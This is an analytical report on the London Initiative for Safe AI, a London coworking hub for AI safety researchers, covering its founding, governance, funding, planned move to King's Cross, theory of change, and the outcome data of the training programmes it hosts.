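# The London Initiative for Safe AI: its theory of change and its role in developing AI safety researchers

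## What LISA is and how it has grown

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that runs a shared office in London for people and organisations working on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its founders believe that new researchers and small organisations become productive sooner when they work in one place, with practical support, experienced colleagues and training programmes nearby.

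Four terms recur in discussions of LISA. Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or coordination of people in a field. LISA is a field-building organisation because its staff run an office for people who do research, rather than doing the research themselves. Much field-building in AI safety aims at the talent pipeline, the sequence of stages from first interest in the subject to doing useful research in it. LISA concentrates on people who are already some way along. A hub is a shared office for one field, with events and practical support for those who work there. When LISA opened, its founders knew of no other office in London that hosted only AI safety professionals. A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities lead, step by step, to the result it wants. LISA's theory begins with desks, meals, legal help and hosted training programmes and ends with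 safer AI systems, and funders and critics have to judge the steps in between.

### Origins and legal form

LISA grew out of MATS, a mentorship programme that pairs people entering AI safety with established researchers. Some participants continue their research in a later phase, the MATS extension, often in London, and they needed office space. In an early funding application, LISA described a team drawn largely from the people who ran MATS. Mike Brozowski, the operations director, had managed the business side of MATS in London, and Joe Murray, who ran the office day to day, had been an operations generalist there. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, the co-directors of MATS, were co-founders and unpaid board members of LISA. The research director, James Fox, came from outside the MATS operation and was finishing an Oxford doctorate on technical AI safety.

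The founders incorporated a company on 19 June 2023, opened the office in September and changed the company's name in October. Its first name was probably MATS London Ltd. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists a grant of $282,300 to an organisation of that name in the second half of 2023. The money came from Lightspeed Grants, a grant round funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. LISA has since named Lightspeed Grants as one of the two funders of its first six months, and no grant on the list is in LISA's name. If LISA was MATS London Ltd, it formally began as the London arm of a single training programme.

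Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced the new centre on the forum LessWrong. At the time, the office housed three small organisations: Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception; Leap Labs, which studies what happens inside AI models (interpretability); and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The MATS extension and ARENA, a technical bootcamp, also used the space, as did remote workers from universities including Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh and companies including Anthropic.

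The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered LISA on 14 January 2025 under its legal name, Safe AI London Ltd. The Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry lists two purposes. The first is to advance education in AI safety for the public benefit by supporting and conducting research, publishing useful results and contributing to public debate. The second is to protect people's health and safety by helping to make sure that developers build AI safely, people use it safely and governments regulate it well. Both are broader than the mission in LISA's launch announcement, which was to make advanced AI systems safer by supporting individual researchers and small organisations. LISA adopted the charitable wording in a later strategy document, which describes advancing AI safety "by supporting education and research". The office's work stayed much the same, and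 the wording probably changed because English law recognises education as a charitable purpose.

LISA's office has moved once. The company's first address was a serviced office building on Commercial Road in east London. LISA's research director wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would probably move to Old Street or Shoreditch, which he thought convenient both for policy experts and for researchers near the technology offices at King's Cross. The charity's registered contact address is now on Holywell Row in Shoreditch.

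By early 2025, LISA had more occupants. In an advertisement for a chief executive, it named Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact as resident organisations and six programmes as users of the space: ARENA, the MATS extension, Pivotal Research, LASR Labs, the PIBBSS Fellowship and Catalyze Impact. Individual researchers there had ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities. These are LISA's own counts, and they measure how many people and groups used the office, not how much it helped them.

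### Members and what they pay

LISA offers affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation memberships. Affiliates mainly attend talks, workshops and other events. Visiting members work from the office for a short stay. Residents are individual researchers with a long-term desk, and organisation members bring a team. Before the move to Shoreditch, the research director expected many applications from researchers based in the United States or Europe who wanted a London desk for a short period, and from British experts who would come in once or twice a week.

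Residents get a desk with a monitor, round-the-clock access, lunches and dinners, meeting rooms and phone booths. LISA also helps with immigration, accommodation and operations. At launch, the founders planned to add fiscal sponsorship and employer-of-record services for people without an institution to support them. As a fiscal sponsor, LISA would receive and manage grants for projects that have no legal entity of their own. As an employer of record, it would legally employ researchers while someone else directed their work.

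Training programmes use the office on separate terms. LISA offers their organisers full workstations, credits for meeting rooms, lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast club and the chance to work alongside technical researchers. LISA has also listed events on its public calendar that go beyond the residents' own projects, including a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, a talk by Tyler Tracy on automating research into AI control (methods for keeping a model safe even if it is untrustworthy), and hackathons organised with BlueDot Impact.

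LISA charges long-term residents rates that vary with their circumstances, and grants cover much of the remaining cost. It hosts a limited number of short-term visitors for free and invites researchers who cannot afford the fee to apply anyway. The split between member fees and donations is not public.

Admission is selective. Fox and colleagues said that they would judge applicants on research competence, "cultural fit" and fit with LISA's mission, and that most residents would need a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference. The founders saw these criteria as protection against supporting weak projects. They also make LISA harder to evaluate, because people chosen for their past research would probably have done fairly well elsewhere.

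### Governance

At first the founders both managed LISA and sat on its board. Fox, Brozowski and Smith all left the board on 25 July 2024, the day the company adopted new articles, according to Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a summary of the company's official filings. Fox and Brozowski continued to lead LISA as its paid research director and operations director, supervised by a board that no longer included them, as is usual in an English charity. LISA had no chief executive before it advertised the post in early 2025, at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000. The chief executive would lead five full-time staff, widen the donor base and produce analyses of LISA's impact.

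As of May 2026, the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page listed six trustees, the people legally responsible for the charity. Charles Ciumei KC, a senior barrister, is the chair. The others are Ryan Kidd, Adam Gleave, David Norman, Andrew Sutton, and Connor Campbell, who joined in March 2026.

Two of the six have close ties to organisations that LISA hosts or resembles. Kidd co-founded LISA while co-directing MATS, whose extension phase is one of the office's main users. He was also a regrantor for Manifund, with a budget to give away through the website where LISA posted its funding application. LISA disclosed this in the application. Gleave comes from FAR AI, an American AI safety research organisation. LISA's founders named FAR AI's office, FAR Labs, as one of the ventures comparable to their own. Gleave had spoken at LISA before he became a trustee.

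Tenants also have a say through an advisory board of people who lead LISA's member organisations. The board's first members included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Callum McDougall of ARENA. The board helps decide which new members LISA admits, and the founders also used it to learn what would keep existing tenants in the building.

There are good reasons for such an arrangement in a small field, where few people can judge AI safety research proposals and most of them already work for one of the organisations concerned. But it gives Kidd an interest on both sides when LISA sets terms for MATS, and it gives current tenants influence over who joins them. Charities commonly handle such conflicts by having the person concerned step out of the decision. The Charity Commission's *Governance SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page showed that LISA had declared no policies, but it also marked the charity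 as recently registered, so the reason may only be that its first annual return had yet to come. Because of these ties, praise for LISA from MATS, or from the tenants on its advisory board, is not an outside opinion.

### Grants and accounts

LISA's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to AI safety. It has published four grants to LISA worth about $3.4 million, nearly half of which came from the most recent grant. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* page lists that grant's date as March 2025.

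| Date | Grant | Value in dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $237,000 | $237,000 | General support |
| March 2024 | £640,000 over two years | $821,248 | London coworking space |
| July 2024 | £563,600 | $739,105 | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | General support |

Open Philanthropy made the first grant through its programme on risks from advanced AI. It made the later ones, beginning with the award for the coworking space, through a programme for "capacity building", its term for much of what others call field-building. It thus came to treat LISA as infrastructure for a field rather than as a research project. If the Lightspeed money went to LISA's company, the known grants total about $3.7 million.

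The founders had hoped for more. In its funding application, some months after opening, LISA set out three possible annual budgets. The basic budget of $1.22 million would pay the staff and keep open an office for 120 researchers. With $2.28 million, LISA could also subsidise desks for individuals and new organisations. The full plan, at $3.74 million, added ten research fellows at about $100,000 each, who would meet the research director every two weeks and report on their progress every three months. The four Open Philanthropy grants together total less than the full plan's budget for one year. When LISA advertised for a chief executive, it called the coworking space its primary project and mentioned no fellowships of its own, so the plan to pay researchers directly seems to have been dropped or postponed.

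Jaan Tallinn's giving also illustrates how few donors fund the whole scene. In the same 2023 list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recorded money from him for Apollo Research, FAR AI, PIBBSS and MATS. LISA and tenants that share its donors could both lose funding if those donors changed their minds, so tenants' fees diversify LISA's income less than they appear to.

Endole's summary of LISA's accounts to 30 June 2024 lists five employees, total assets of £517,020 and debts of about £214,000, leaving net assets of £303,040. Only about £26,000 of the assets was cash in the bank, shortly before Open Philanthropy's July grant. The summary gives no figure for turnover, so the share of LISA's costs that members cover remains unknown. The accounts predate LISA's charity registration and its largest grant, and cover a much smaller organisation than the one that has now signed for a new building.

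### The move to King's Cross

LISA's chief executive is now Krzysztof Bar. News came in December 2026 that LISA had agreed to rent 82,000 square feet over six floors of The Reflector in King's Cross, about two-fifths of the building. The details come from La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026), which appears to reprint a story from the property news service Bisnow. The deal is a pre-let, a commitment to rent space before it is finished, and LISA expects to move in during 2027. The Reflector is the second building on Tribeca, a life sciences and innovation campus that Reef + Partners and BlackRock Real Estate are developing.

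Even at a generous 150 square feet a person, the new 82,000-square-foot space would hold more than 500 people, compared with the 120 researchers in LISA's early budget. Bar said that LISA had outgrown its current space and that the new one would have room for organisations "that do not exist yet".

LISA is moving into an expensive neighbourhood while AI companies are expanding their London offices. *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand* (Koopman, 2026) reports that these companies took more than 700,000 square feet in the first half of 2026, over twice their total for all of 2025. Around King's Cross, according to La Vie Zine, OpenAI has agreed to take 89,000 square feet, barely more than LISA, and Anthropic has leased 158,000. Being near them suits LISA, which wants its members to meet researchers from the large laboratories. But LISA is a charity with about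 $3.4 million in known Open Philanthropy grants, and it is renting in the same market as two of the best-funded companies in the world. It has not published the rent or said who will pay it. The known grants could not pay for a building of this size for long, so the move depends on much larger donations, several hundred paying occupants, or a combination of the two.

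## Why LISA thinks new researchers need a hub

In their launch announcement, Fox and colleagues gave their reasons for thinking that London needed a hub for AI safety. Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. AI safety has no settled methods, so it needs more researchers and more research agendas than existing institutions support. A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a researcher or group pursues over years.
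2. London has the leading AI companies, government contacts and skilled people who cannot or will not move to the San Francisco Bay Area.
3. Many trained people stall before they do productive research.
4. A specialist office with practical support removes the obstacles in their way.
5. The people and organisations that result make advanced AI safer.

The rest of the argument could still hold if London were the wrong city. The conclusion depends on all four of the other premises, so doubt about any one of them is doubt about the conclusion. Studies of shared workspaces could test whether an office speeds up research. The remaining premises concern the field, the city and what happens to finished research.

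### A field without settled methods

Fox and colleagues called AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning its researchers share no standard framework. They thought that the most useful agendas might not exist yet, and that almost all existing ones, including those at companies, universities and governments, lacked money and attention. Universities had traditionally done fundamental research for the public good, but the founders thought AI was developing so unprecedentedly fast that new institutions had to complement them. Their examples were two American hubs, Constellation and FAR Labs, and the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

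Since nobody knows which research agenda will succeed, LISA planned to support many different ones, so that one mistaken idea would not make them all fail. The founders expected some to fail. This plan is sensible, but it is in tension with LISA's admissions policy, because a committee that selects on past research and consults existing tenants will tend to prefer agendas that established researchers already recognise.

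The founders also anticipated the objection that the government's AI Security Institute made LISA redundant. They replied that the institute concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models, while LISA would be a place for fundamental research, and that Apollo Research, a LISA tenant, was one of the institute's partners. This reply is now out of date because the institute also funds research on making AI follow human intentions. It launched a fund for this work, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with over £15 million. It has since announced the first 60 grants and raised the total to £27 million, roughly ten times LISA's known grants. LISA can still argue that a grant does not come with a desk or colleagues.

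Although public funding for AI safety has increased, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both funding and staff.

### The case for London

According to the founders, London was the only city outside the Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. It also had researchers and software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't move to California because of visas, partners, families or cultural ties. The government had hosted the first AI safety summit and made immigration easier for researchers. Officials and researchers were within half an hour of one another, and visitors from the rest of Britain, Europe and the United States could reach the city easily. MATS regularly brought participants and mentors to London, partly because Britain's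 visa rules were more favourable than America's.

The point about companies is stronger now than when the founders made it. OpenAI employed about 200 people in London in April 2026, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*, and planned to make the city its largest research hub outside the United States. Those 200 include sales and customer support staff as well as researchers. The new office will hold 544 people. OpenAI's neighbours in King's Cross include Google DeepMind, Meta and the self-driving company Wayve (150sec, 2026).

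Large companies nearby also compete for the same people. The founders asked whether, if a few people produce most of the valuable research, those people would all take jobs in industry anyway. They answered that helping residents into AI safety jobs in industry was part of LISA's mission, that the best researchers would also have good offers outside AI safety and so needed an attractive place to work, and that industry did not support many of the agendas LISA wanted to sustain. The last point is the strongest, because a researcher whose agenda no company will fund may have nowhere else to work, while someone Google DeepMind would have hired anyway did not need LISA to get the job.

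London's government connections have become more useful but less unusual. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute with drawing top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. But ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have similar bodies. LISA has also become less unusual within London. GovAI, which does research on AI governance, hosted a fellowship cohort there in 2025 and experimented with offering co-working space in a new office.

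Fox, Brozowski and colleagues posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader wanted a central venue for meetings. This reader had often travelled to London for policy work and visited four or five places in a day. The reader also thought that a 70/30 split between technical and non-technical work left too little room for policy people. LISA replied that it had no rigid split and that residents could host visitors.

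The founders did not estimate how many people in or near London would do AI safety research but would not move to California. The case for a London hub depends more on that number than on how many companies have offices there.

### Where trained people stall

The announcement includes a diagram of the talent pipeline, from motivated and talented individuals to researchers who produce high-impact AI safety work. LISA aims to help people move from Phase 3 to Phase 4, because its founders think this step is hard to make alone. They give the example of someone who has finished MATS or a relevant doctorate and still struggles to find a post.

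A physicist who has just finished MATS with a good result in interpretability might find few jobs to apply for. LISA's founders thought that existing organisations and universities offered far too few posts for the size of the problem.

Ruth then wins a small grant and works from her flat. She has nobody to challenge her ideas or keep her motivated, and the founders believe researchers are less productive alone. They concluded that support should go mostly to people who already have mentors or collaborators, or whose record suggests they would work well with new ones. Ruth qualifies if her MATS mentor stays in touch. Someone more isolated might not qualify, even though they need colleagues more.

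After some months, Ruth decides to start a small organisation. Four more obstacles now face her, all of which Fox and colleagues listed as barriers to new organisations:

- **Finding co-founders.** Without a large network, she struggles to find a partner, a first employee or research collaborators.
- **Legal administration.** She has to create a legal entity before she can receive grants as an organisation, which takes time away from research. A fiscal sponsor could spare her this.
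- **Unsuitable offices.** In an ordinary shared office, she cannot talk freely about sensitive research. Nobody there can help her set up a machine-learning package or spend ten minutes looking for flaws in her latest idea.
- **Lack of recognition.** When she organises a workshop, she cannot attract well-known speakers, because few people have heard of her organisation.

The founders gave no figures for how often each obstacle stops someone. An office can help with some obstacles more than others. LISA can easily give Ruth a private meeting room, but it would need money for salaries to give her a job.

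### What LISA planned to provide

LISA planned four outputs, most of which match at least one obstacle.

| Output | What LISA planned | Obstacles it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A supportive and collaborative research environment | Desks, meeting rooms, meals, operational and research support, and colleagues with different views | Isolation, finding co-founders, unsuitable offices |
| Financial stability, recognition and accountability | Subsidised overheads, fiscal sponsorship, legal and immigration help, and annual research fellowships | Few jobs, legal administration, lack of recognition |
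| A leading centre in London | Selective admission, prominent speakers, workshops, and ties to other hubs and the government's institute | Lack of recognition, finding co-founders |
| Quality and diversity among new researchers and organisations | Hosting programmes such as MATS and ARENA | None directly; it serves the aim of more researchers and agendas |

Only the fellowships, which LISA seems to have shelved, would have given Ruth an income. In its funding application, LISA estimated that the basic office would cost about $10,000 a year for each researcher, a tenth of the cost of a fellow. It may have kept the desks because they were so much cheaper. A desk lowers Ruth's costs, but she still needs a grant or an employer to pay her rent.

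Hosting training programmes does not help people who have already finished one. It brings more graduates to the point where Ruth got stuck, although it also brings their mentors into the building.

### What the field is short of

The training programmes' own figures suggest that most of their graduates stay in the field, so trained people probably don't often stall for good. LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. MATS reports 80% for people who took part before 2025, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring. The review suggests that shorter or remote programmes probably do worse. These percentages also don't show how long people like Ruth spent looking for work.

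The market for junior staff looks difficult. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of the posts, about four, were open to early-career applicants, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count is small, and it leaves out the leading AI companies and jobs that organisations fill through their networks. But *Talent Constraints* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone.

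MATS Research's explanation, based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, is that technical organisations mainly lacked senior people who could supervise others. Even an organisation with enough money can take on only so many juniors before the quality of mentoring falls. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they trust a reference from a respected colleague more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Some larger organisations had room to grow, but their own headcount limits stopped them. The report is a synthesis of impressions, not a statistical study.

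If MATS is right, jobs for juniors are scarce because supervisors are scarce, and more desks will not produce more supervisors. But the same interviews suggest that a hub has another benefit, which the founders barely mentioned. Employers complained that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to show who could work independently. If Ruth spends a year a few desks away from senior researchers at Apollo Research, they may come to know her well enough to hire or recommend her, a chance that a good researcher outside the building would not get.

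Other kinds of people are also in short supply. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), Ryan Kidd of MATS calls research management a substantial bottleneck because it requires both familiarity with the research and management experience. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that the "low-hanging fruit" in field-building was to find more "amplifiers", MATS's term for people who support others' research, for example by managing projects. *Talent Constraints* also describes a shortage of experienced operations staff. It found anecdotes but no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, whom LISA particularly wanted to help.

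AI safety is probably limited less by a shortage of money than by a shortage of people to allocate it. According to *Talent Constraints*, 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and they pass over promising projects for lack of time. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money, so projects it will not fund can still lack money. *Talent Constraints* predicted that a stock-market listing by Anthropic would bring in more money than the field could manage, and Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026.

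Much of this evidence comes from a small group of connected people. Kidd co-founded LISA, helped edit the MATS report and gave feedback on *Talent Constraints*. That review's author had been in the field for four months and warns that most of it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. However, an organisation that trains junior researchers has little to gain from reporting that they are plentiful, which makes the finding easier to believe.

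AI may reduce the need for juniors further. MATS Research's interviewees thought that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when an AI has designed code badly, while junior engineers often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite all of it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years.

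MATS distinguishes "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established agenda, from "connectors", who create new agendas. Employers interviewed in late 2025 mostly wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the change may come sooner.

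This supports the founders' view that the field needs more agendas, but weakens their view that it needs more researchers. In a field where AI runs many of the experiments, a hub that gave Ruth time to develop her own agenda would be more useful than one that mostly added beginners. It is also unclear how to produce connectors. They need "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and scope them well, which MATS describes as perhaps the hardest skill to cultivate.

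### From research to safer AI

The announcement contains less argument for its last premise than for the others. The founders wanted LISA, within two years, to have alumni in important positions in industry, academia and government, and members who had found new agendas that help people understand and control advanced AI. They did not explain in any detail how those results would change the systems that companies build.

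A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised three concerns about LISA's theory of change: it had no dates and did not specify who would do what, its last stages relied on a single channel with no backup, and it had so many stages that AI development might overtake it. The commenter suggested a critical path plan, which identifies the tasks that would delay the whole project if they ran late, and cited NASA's use of one for Apollo. LISA answered another comment on the post but not this one.

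The complaint about dates is fair, since a two-year vision for an office is not a schedule for making AI safer. The complaint about a single channel is only partly right, because LISA's research could influence AI either through published methods that companies adopt or through alumni who work in companies and government, though both routes lead to the same few companies.

According to MATS's interviews, leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. That work includes making sure that a change that reduces harmful outputs doesn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. People outside the companies cannot study it, and the companies mostly give it to engineers they already employ. Ruth could therefore develop a good method at LISA and have little say in whether anyone used it. Alumni in government would also depend on the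 companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

### How LISA's stated mission changed

LISA has described its mission in several ways. In its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum and in its funding application, LISA planned to build a home for AI safety research by "incubating" individual researchers and small organisations. In the LessWrong version of the announcement, its mission is to "accommodate" professional AI safety projects and give them resources, community and support. LISA probably edited the LessWrong text later, since the forum post is marked as a duplicate of it. LISA's later strategy document also uses the word "accommodate".

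Incubation is a more ambitious promise than accommodation, because an incubator takes some responsibility for whether its organisations succeed, while an office only has to house its projects well. The argument about stalled graduates depends on the more ambitious promise, since it requires Ruth to get further at LISA than she would have elsewhere. LISA's more modest wording fits what it went on to do, which was mainly to run an office.

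The people LISA means to help have changed less. Its members' page in 2026 still has the launch announcement's language about "empowering individual researchers and small organisations". The page doesn't mention incubating organisations, but new organisations are part of the reason for the move to King's Cross. Training programmes also became more prominent. In a November 2024 advertisement for a front-of-house coordinator, LISA listed "upskilling programmes" alongside researchers and small organisations as groups its hub existed to empower.

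## The training programmes LISA hosts and their results

The upskilling programmes at LISA are separate organisations that select their own participants, employ their own staff and raise their own money. Open Philanthropy, which made LISA's largest grants, also funds some of these programmes directly. Its *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010 to LASR Labs, and it also supports ARENA. When a graduate of one of these programmes finds a job, LISA can claim credit for, at most, what its office contributed.

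A newcomer might start with an introductory course, learn to code experiments at a bootcamp, do a research project under a mentor and then found an organisation. Few people take every step, and many follow a different order. For example, eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer 2026 bootcamp came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

### Introductory courses and the ARENA bootcamp

BlueDot Impact runs its introductory courses mostly online. In 2026 their subjects included technical AI safety, AI governance and strategy for artificial general intelligence. LISA has classed BlueDot as a resident organisation, not a programme, so LISA's office probably housed mainly BlueDot's staff.

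BlueDot has followed up 342 people who took a course in 2022. When BlueDot accepted them, 18 were working on AI safety, and two years later about 123 were, or more than a third. BlueDot compared the careers of the 105 newcomers with the plans in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 already hoped to enter it, and they said that the course helped them do so sooner or more effectively. The course's effect is therefore clearest for the first 20, who make up about 6% of participants.

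ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the programming that much AI safety research requires. Its latest bootcamp, ARENA 8.0, ran at LISA for five weeks in May and June 2026. Participants could spend the first week revising the basics of neural networks. They then spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want) and designing tests of AI models. They finished with a project of their own. Participants programmed in pairs and could ask a teaching assistant for help.

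ARENA received 571 applications, about 200 more than for the previous round, and selected participants through a coding test and interviews. Its impact report gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35. The higher figure is probably right, because eight people could not attend and 27 started, one of whom left partway through. Applications have grown, but the cohorts have stayed about the same size, with 28 participants in ARENA 5.0, 27 in ARENA 6.0 and 29 in ARENA 7.0. Participants' average enjoyment rating has varied between 8.8 and 9.7 out of 10, with no clear trend.

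ARENA 8.0's participants rated their own skills before and after the course. Their average score rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing models. They guessed that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. ARENA compares this with the programme's five weeks, but the guesses cover only the four taught weeks, so participants thought they had learned about 2.4 times as fast as they would have alone. They thought the reinforcement learning week had saved them more than two weeks of study, but the week on testing models only a few days. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to study at all.

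### Mentored research

At LASR Labs, each team of three or four people writes one academic paper in 13 weeks. Their supervisor usually comes from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research or a leading British university. Participants spend the first week judging possible projects and choosing the ones they prefer, and teams form at the end of it. LASR Labs added this week to develop research taste, which MATS's interviewees considered very hard to teach. It selects participants through a skills assessment and an interview, and past participants have included undergraduates and engineers with a decade at Google. Participants in the January 2027 round will receive £15,000 for living expenses. The summer 2026 round offered £11,000, according to an advertisement on a mailing list for women in machine learning (Nawab, 2026).

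Pivotal's fellowship lasts nine weeks, and each fellow has their own project. It had about 25 places at LISA in summer 2026. Fellows meet an outside mentor every week and also get weekly help from a research manager with project scope, obstacles and career plans. Since 2025, people have applied to work with particular mentors. Pivotal explains in *Applications open* that it made this change to give projects a sound scope from the start. The fellowship also covers governance and the overlap between AI and biology, so it suits people who do not want to train models. Most fellows write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, according to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, and about 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months.

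The PIBBSS Fellowship pairs mentors in AI safety with researchers from other disciplines that study intelligent behaviour, such as biology and the social sciences. It has usually lasted about three months.

MATS is the largest of the mentored programmes. In an analysis of its selection process, MATS reported about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest, and mentors then ranked their own applicants. The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and most fellows have spent it in Berkeley, California. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and most also meet a research manager every week.

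London has mattered more for the MATS extension, which now lasts 6 to 12 months and accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply. In spring 2024, when the extension lasted four months, about 16 of its 36 participants (45%) chose LISA. Of the London group, 58% worked from the office regularly, 25% came less often and 17% hardly came at all, so a count of everyone with access to LISA would have overstated regular use of the office.

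### Catalyze Impact's eleven organisations

Catalyze Impact ran a pilot programme for founders in London in winter 2024/25, with help from LISA's office staff. At the end, Catalyze Impact introduced eleven organisations that had taken part:

- Wiser Human and Luthien work on AI control, and Anchor Research tests how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks.
- Lyra Research and a company then operating in stealth planned to automate AI safety research.
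- TamperSec was building an enclosure that detects tampering with AI hardware.
- Netholabs records the brains of mice, as a step towards simulating whole brains on computers.
- More Light protects insiders who report wrongdoing at AI companies, and AI Leadership Collective runs fellowships for those companies' employees.
- Live Theory and Aintelope were developing unusual approaches to alignment, the first through research tools that adapt to their context and the second through mechanisms borrowed from biology.

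Some had received their first funding, but most were still looking for money. Anchor Research could use as little as $50,000, while TamperSec had plans for up to $2 million. It is unclear how many of the eleven were still operating in late 2026.

Eleven is probably too high even as a count of new organisations, because TamperSec's founder had been working on it full time since September 2024, before the winter programme. Seven of the eleven had a single named founder, although LISA's founders considered finding co-founders one of the main obstacles to starting an organisation. Only four listed London as a base, and one of those was also based in San Francisco. Several of the others were in the United States or planned to move there, so the programme did not keep many of the founders it brought to London.

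### Which programmes are still at LISA

ARENA, Pivotal and LASR Labs used the office in summer 2026, and LASR Labs will return in January 2027. In its notice for the January round, LASR Labs also named Apollo Research and two newer arrivals at LISA that run their own fellowships: the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

It is less certain that the MATS extension is still at LISA. LASR Labs named it among the groups there in 2025, but the notice for January 2027 omits it, and MATS now refers to "our London office", which could mean separate premises or space at LISA. BlueDot Impact was still at LISA in March 2026, according to Nawab, but the later notice omits it too. In early 2025 LISA named PIBBSS and Catalyze Impact as users of the office, but neither appears in the 2026 lists. These lists give examples and may be incomplete, so an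 omission is only weak evidence that a group has left.

### How good the outcome figures are

The programmes measure success at different times and in different ways, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

| Group | Who answered, and when | Working in AI safety | Papers and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 8.0 | All 26, on the last day | 6 had full-time jobs due to start within four months | Not measured |
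| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 18 of 36, about five months afterwards | 61% full time | 75% published something; 1 organisation founded |
| MATS alumni from before 2024 | 72 people (46%), mostly in early to mid 2024 | 78% | Not given here |
| MATS headline figures, June 2026 | No sample size | 80% of alumni from before 2025 | More than 200 papers; about 10% founded organisations |
| LASR Labs headline figures, 2026 | No sample size or date | 90% | Half of the spring 2025 papers accepted at NeurIPS |

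ARENA's figures for ARENA 8.0 come closest to a complete count, but they only run to the last day of the course. All six people with jobs had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA and LISA. ARENA describes these two as "counterfactual placements", although neither had a job yet. The course's known effect on employment is therefore two promising applications. A survey a year later would be far more informative.

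Missing responses matter most for MATS, which heard from 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, or 72 of about 157. About 56 of the 72 were working on alignment, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably nearer the top of that range, because people's careers are often visible online and an organisation would notice if most of its alumni had left the field. In its recruiting material, MATS (2026) gives a similar, newer figure of 80%, alongside a total of more than 500 fellows, but nobody outside MATS can check how it calculated the 80%.

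MATS's 2025 survey does not establish what share of its alumni work at AI safety organisations. It drew 123 replies, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The summary gives the share as 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, while the accompanying table gives at least 83% for every cohort it lists.

The follow-up of the 2024 extension is more useful because it reports failures. Three of the 18 people who replied were unemployed. Many had hoped to join a leading AI company's safety team, but none had clearly managed it. A third were doing independent research. In the larger alumni survey, 29% were independent researchers, and MATS counted them among the 78%. MATS would therefore count Ruth, alone in her flat between Phase 3 and Phase 4, as a success. So a programme can report that four-fifths of its alumni work in AI safety while many of them still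 have the problem LISA wants to solve.

LASR Labs has the highest percentage, 90%, but gives the least information about it. Five papers by teams of three or four would mean only 15 to 20 participants in 2024, so a few people's careers could change that figure noticeably. Its publication record is easier to verify. All five of its 2024 papers were accepted at workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. LASR Labs reports that half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort were accepted at the main conference, which is more selective.

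The result also depends on what counts as "AI safety". Three early MATS alumni described their work as AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. One worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and another helped start companies meant to improve safety. A different researcher could reasonably have classified either one's work as safety.

### Selection and double counting

All of these programmes choose people who were already likely to do well. MATS made offers to about 5% of applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and ARENA to about 6%, and Tobias H of Pivotal puts the rate for many programmes in the field between 1% and 5%. Good programmers with a strong interest in AI safety would often have entered the field without help.

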